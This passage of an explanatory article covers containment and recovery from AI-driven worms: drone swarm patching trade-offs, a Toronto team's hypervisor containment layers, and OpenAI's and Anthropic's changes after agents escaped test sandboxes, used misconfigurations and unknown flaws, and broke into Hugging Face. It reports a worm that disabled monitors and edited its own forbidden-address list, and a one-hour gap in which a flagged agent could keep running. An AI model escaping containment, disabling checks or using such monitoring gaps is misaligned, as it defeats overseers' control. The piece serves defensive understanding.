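These percentages understate how many devices quarantine involves. Each firewall covers about 0.126 square kilometres, so 115 randomly placed firewalls (9 per cent) cover roughly 60 per cent of the area, allowing for overlaps. The 77 firewalls at 6 per cent cover about the same share if they hardly overlap. In both cases, around 60 per cent of the devices have to obey a firewall. The result also fits the percolation threshold of 4.5 neighbours, since the devices start with an average of ten and the unprotected ones keep about four.

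The design assumes that malware arrives as code a device can submit for approval. An attack on a flaw in the radio software might take over a device before it submits any code. The simulated devices also did not move, and ElSawy and colleagues list movement as an open problem because an infected device can travel through a protected zone. For drones, charging docks would be a natural place for firewalls, since every drone has to return to one.

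### What it costs to patch a flying swarm

Finding infected or vulnerable drones is only useful if the owner can spare them from service. Wang and colleagues simulated 500 drones with a communication radius of 10 metres, a fifth of them malicious, while an attacker moved from drone to drone between the 10th and 30th seconds. One defence patched each flaw as soon as it found it, and its overhead rose in sharp spikes because each patch interrupted the drone's service.

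Their own method uses several language-model agents to trace the attacker's possible paths. It then prioritises repairs to flaws that appear on many paths or lie close to important systems. It had the lowest average overhead of the four defences they compared, but they don't report how many drones the attacker captured. A defence that patches less will also interrupt less, so the lower overhead doesn't show that the swarm was safer.

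Patching a swarm quickly conflicts with keeping it in service. If patching takes a drone out of service for ten minutes, the owner of a 500-drone swarm could patch them all at once and have none flying for those ten minutes. Patching 25 at a time would keep 95 per cent of them flying but take 3 hours and 20 minutes. In that time, a worm that doubles its infections every hour could increase them tenfold if the patching didn't slow it.

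Theoretical work supports acting quickly in some conditions. Farooq and Zhu (2019), in *Modeling, Analysis, and Mitigation of Dynamic Botnet Formation in Wireless IoT Networks*, found that the cost of patching rises ever more steeply as malware spreads faster. *Optimal Patching in Clustered Malware Epidemics* (2014) proves that if each additional simultaneous patch costs less than the last, the best policy is to patch at the maximum rate up to a certain time and then stop. A delivery firm that has already cancelled the day's flights might meet this condition, because grounding another drone costs it almost nothing, but a rescue team that needs at least 400 drones in the air does not.

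### How the Toronto team contained its worm

Guan and colleagues had to keep their own worm from escaping while letting it take full control of the machines it attacked. The worm could then switch off any firewall, monitor or kill switch on the same machine, and it had already edited its own list of forbidden addresses. Their rule was that "containment enforcement must reside in a privilege domain the agent cannot reach."

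They put the enforcement in the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines and controls what each can access. They rejected containers, which are lighter, because a container shares the core of its operating system with the host, and an intruder who exploits a flaw there can get out. The containment had four layers:

1. Traffic filtering. The hypervisor's firewall blocked everything leaving a virtual machine except the kinds of traffic on a short list.
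2. A package cache in place of the internet. When the worm tried to download software, a proxy answered with copies that the team had saved beforehand, or with an error.
3. Server isolation. The laboratory's own servers couldn't open connections to the internet either, in case the worm's traffic got as far as the proxy and the proxy tried to pass it on.
4. A launch check. Before starting, each copy had to get permission from a service on the hypervisor, which refused if the request came from outside the test network or if any containment rule had changed.

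The launch check guards only against accidents, such as a researcher starting the worm on a laptop. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that someone who wanted to misuse the code could delete the check. The other layers don't depend on the worm's own code. A separate program checked the routing rule for web traffic every 60 seconds and restored it if necessary.

The Toronto team's package cache resembles the store through which OpenAI's agents escaped, but the team filled the cache in advance and then cut off its outside access. OpenAI's store could fetch new material from outside, and agents could write to it.

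The researchers report no escape, but they later found a gap in the isolation. A worm with full control of a virtual machine could have sent packets with a false return address to the hypervisor, though the risk was small because it couldn't have received replies. They also consider the machines with physically attached GPUs less well isolated, because these have more direct access to hardware.

To escape, the worm would have had to find a new flaw in well-maintained software such as the hypervisor, and its 2025 model had shown no sign that it could. This is less reassuring for stronger models, since OpenAI said that its agents had used previously unknown flaws in July. Guan and colleagues want independent experts to review the containment of such experiments separately from the science.

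The same rule applies to a drone whose companion computer runs an AI agent. The agent can access a list of permitted commands stored on that computer, but may not be able to access one stored on a separate chip.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

Both companies concluded that they had relied on too few barriers. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes a new design that assumes an intruder may already control any single machine or service. High-risk work must run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network control and must not reach the internet, even indirectly, except through a cache for specific needs. OpenAI is also isolating or replacing shared services and adding alarms for unusual volumes of outgoing data.

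A second barrier adds much less protection if it can fail together with the first, for example because the same staff set up both from the same mistaken list. OpenAI says it is building tools to attack its own barriers regularly, which could reveal such mistakes.

OpenAI has also extended the automatic monitoring of its models' written reasoning and actions. The system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of a concerning event. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work. An agent could therefore run for up to an hour after the event, about as long as Palisade's agents needed to make one copy of themselves. For this reason, OpenAI is working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds.

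OpenAI claims that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It made that estimate knowing what the attack looked like, so the estimate doesn't show how well the monitoring would detect a different attack.

When testing models, Anthropic had depended largely on the test environment being set up correctly, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It has since added a classifier that checks for attempts to escape or unexpected internet access, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic reviewed its recent internal tests and found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox tooling to reach outside systems, but it did find several misconfigurations that models had used.

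Outside testers who use models with reduced safeguards must now commit to rules. Tests should run without internet access by default, and testers should confirm each time that the model is isolated, partly by having it try to escape under close supervision. They should also confirm that each exercise has a solution. Doing so might have removed much of the pressure behind the July attack. Anthropic has added an exercise with no permitted solution to its own pre-release tests, to see what a model does when it can't succeed honestly.

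Anthropic had begun its wider security work in April, before the incidents. It blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, made internal services verify each other's identity, and reduced the number of accounts with permanent access to model weights. About 150 product engineers temporarily moved to security, reliability and privacy work. The break-ins started from a testing partner's machines, so these measures did not prevent them. A company therefore has to apply its limits wherever its models run.

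These are the companies' own accounts, though Anthropic says it plans to work with METR on an independent review. Anthropic's monitoring may also have a weakness that is hard to test, because the company found that it had accidentally trained on the written reasoning in a fraction of runs. It tries to avoid this because such training could teach a model to hide its real reasoning from a monitor.

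### Recovering after a spread

According to the security company SecureLayer7, after the July attack Hugging Face closed the flaws, removed the agents' foothold, rebuilt the affected machines, and cancelled and replaced credentials. In such a cleanup, staff have to disconnect infected machines before they change passwords, because a worm that is still running may read the new ones.

Even reliable inspections can miss copies of a worm that has spread to many machines. If a worm has infected 200 machines and each inspection has a 99 per cent chance of detecting it, the chance of finding all 200 copies is 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13 per cent, and on average two remain. Rebuilding every machine that might have been infected is usually safer than searching each one and trusting the result.

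Rebuilding a machine means erasing it and installing an image, a stored copy of its software meant to predate the attack. The image may still contain the flaw that let the worm in, or the worm itself if someone made the image after the infection. Malware in the firmware can also survive reinstalling the operating system, and an infected robot could block an update while reporting that it had accepted it. Guidelines that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2018 therefore recommend a protected way of restoring firmware that doesn't depend on the damaged copy.

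Any remaining copy can reinfect cleaned machines, and Guan and colleagues warn that their worm could do this. If R is still 4, one missed copy can lead to 256 new infections in the fourth generation. If the owner has brought R below 1 by fixing flaws and changing passwords before reconnecting anything, a missed copy will probably die out.

Some drones will be in storage or at another site during the clean-up. If someone switches one on three months later, it may still carry the worm and accept the cancelled keys. The fleet's server should verify that the drone runs current software before letting it rejoin. Shared storage needs cleaning too, as OpenAI found when later agents used notes that earlier ones had left behind.

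Defenders may also need their own AI model. OpenAI says Hugging Face had begun reconstructing the attack with open models before the two companies were in contact. The Cloud Security Alliance calls this a workaround for the safeguards on commercial models, which can block the analysis of an attack. It advises companies to test an open model in advance.

### Closed fleets and open-weight models

The owner of a closed drone fleet can use nearly all of these measures. Such a fleet is under what Reid and colleagues call singular governance, meaning that one organisation has authority over the entire system. They contrast this with open environments, which have no central authority. Open-weight models fall into the second category.

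| Measure | Closed drone fleet | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Signed software and secure boot | The owner decides what may start | Each computer's owner decides |
| Cancelling keys | Can exclude a single drone | Weights need no key to run |
| Binding to hardware | Works for the owner's own programs | Too late once the weights are public |
| Blocking outgoing traffic | A short list of destinations is enough | Each network needs its own list |
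| Finding every copy | The owner has a list of machines | Nobody has such a list |

An AI company that keeps its model's weights private can close a user's account or change the model's safeguards. Guan and colleagues point out that these controls can't stop a worm that runs its own model on hijacked GPUs, because no single company controls the model, the harness and the machines. The owners of those machines have to keep the worm out, and some have better security than others. Cloud companies that rent out GPUs can probably help most, since they can check their customers and notice when a machine starts serving a model its customer never installed.

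A fleet owner doesn't have to control every copy of an open-weight model to protect the fleet. If the drones run only approved software, the model can't start on them through the normal route. It could still fly them from a server with an operator's stolen login. Signed firmware, secure boot and attestation wouldn't detect this, because the model wouldn't need to install anything on a drone. To guard against this, the owner needs short-lived logins and a limit on which commands any one account can give.
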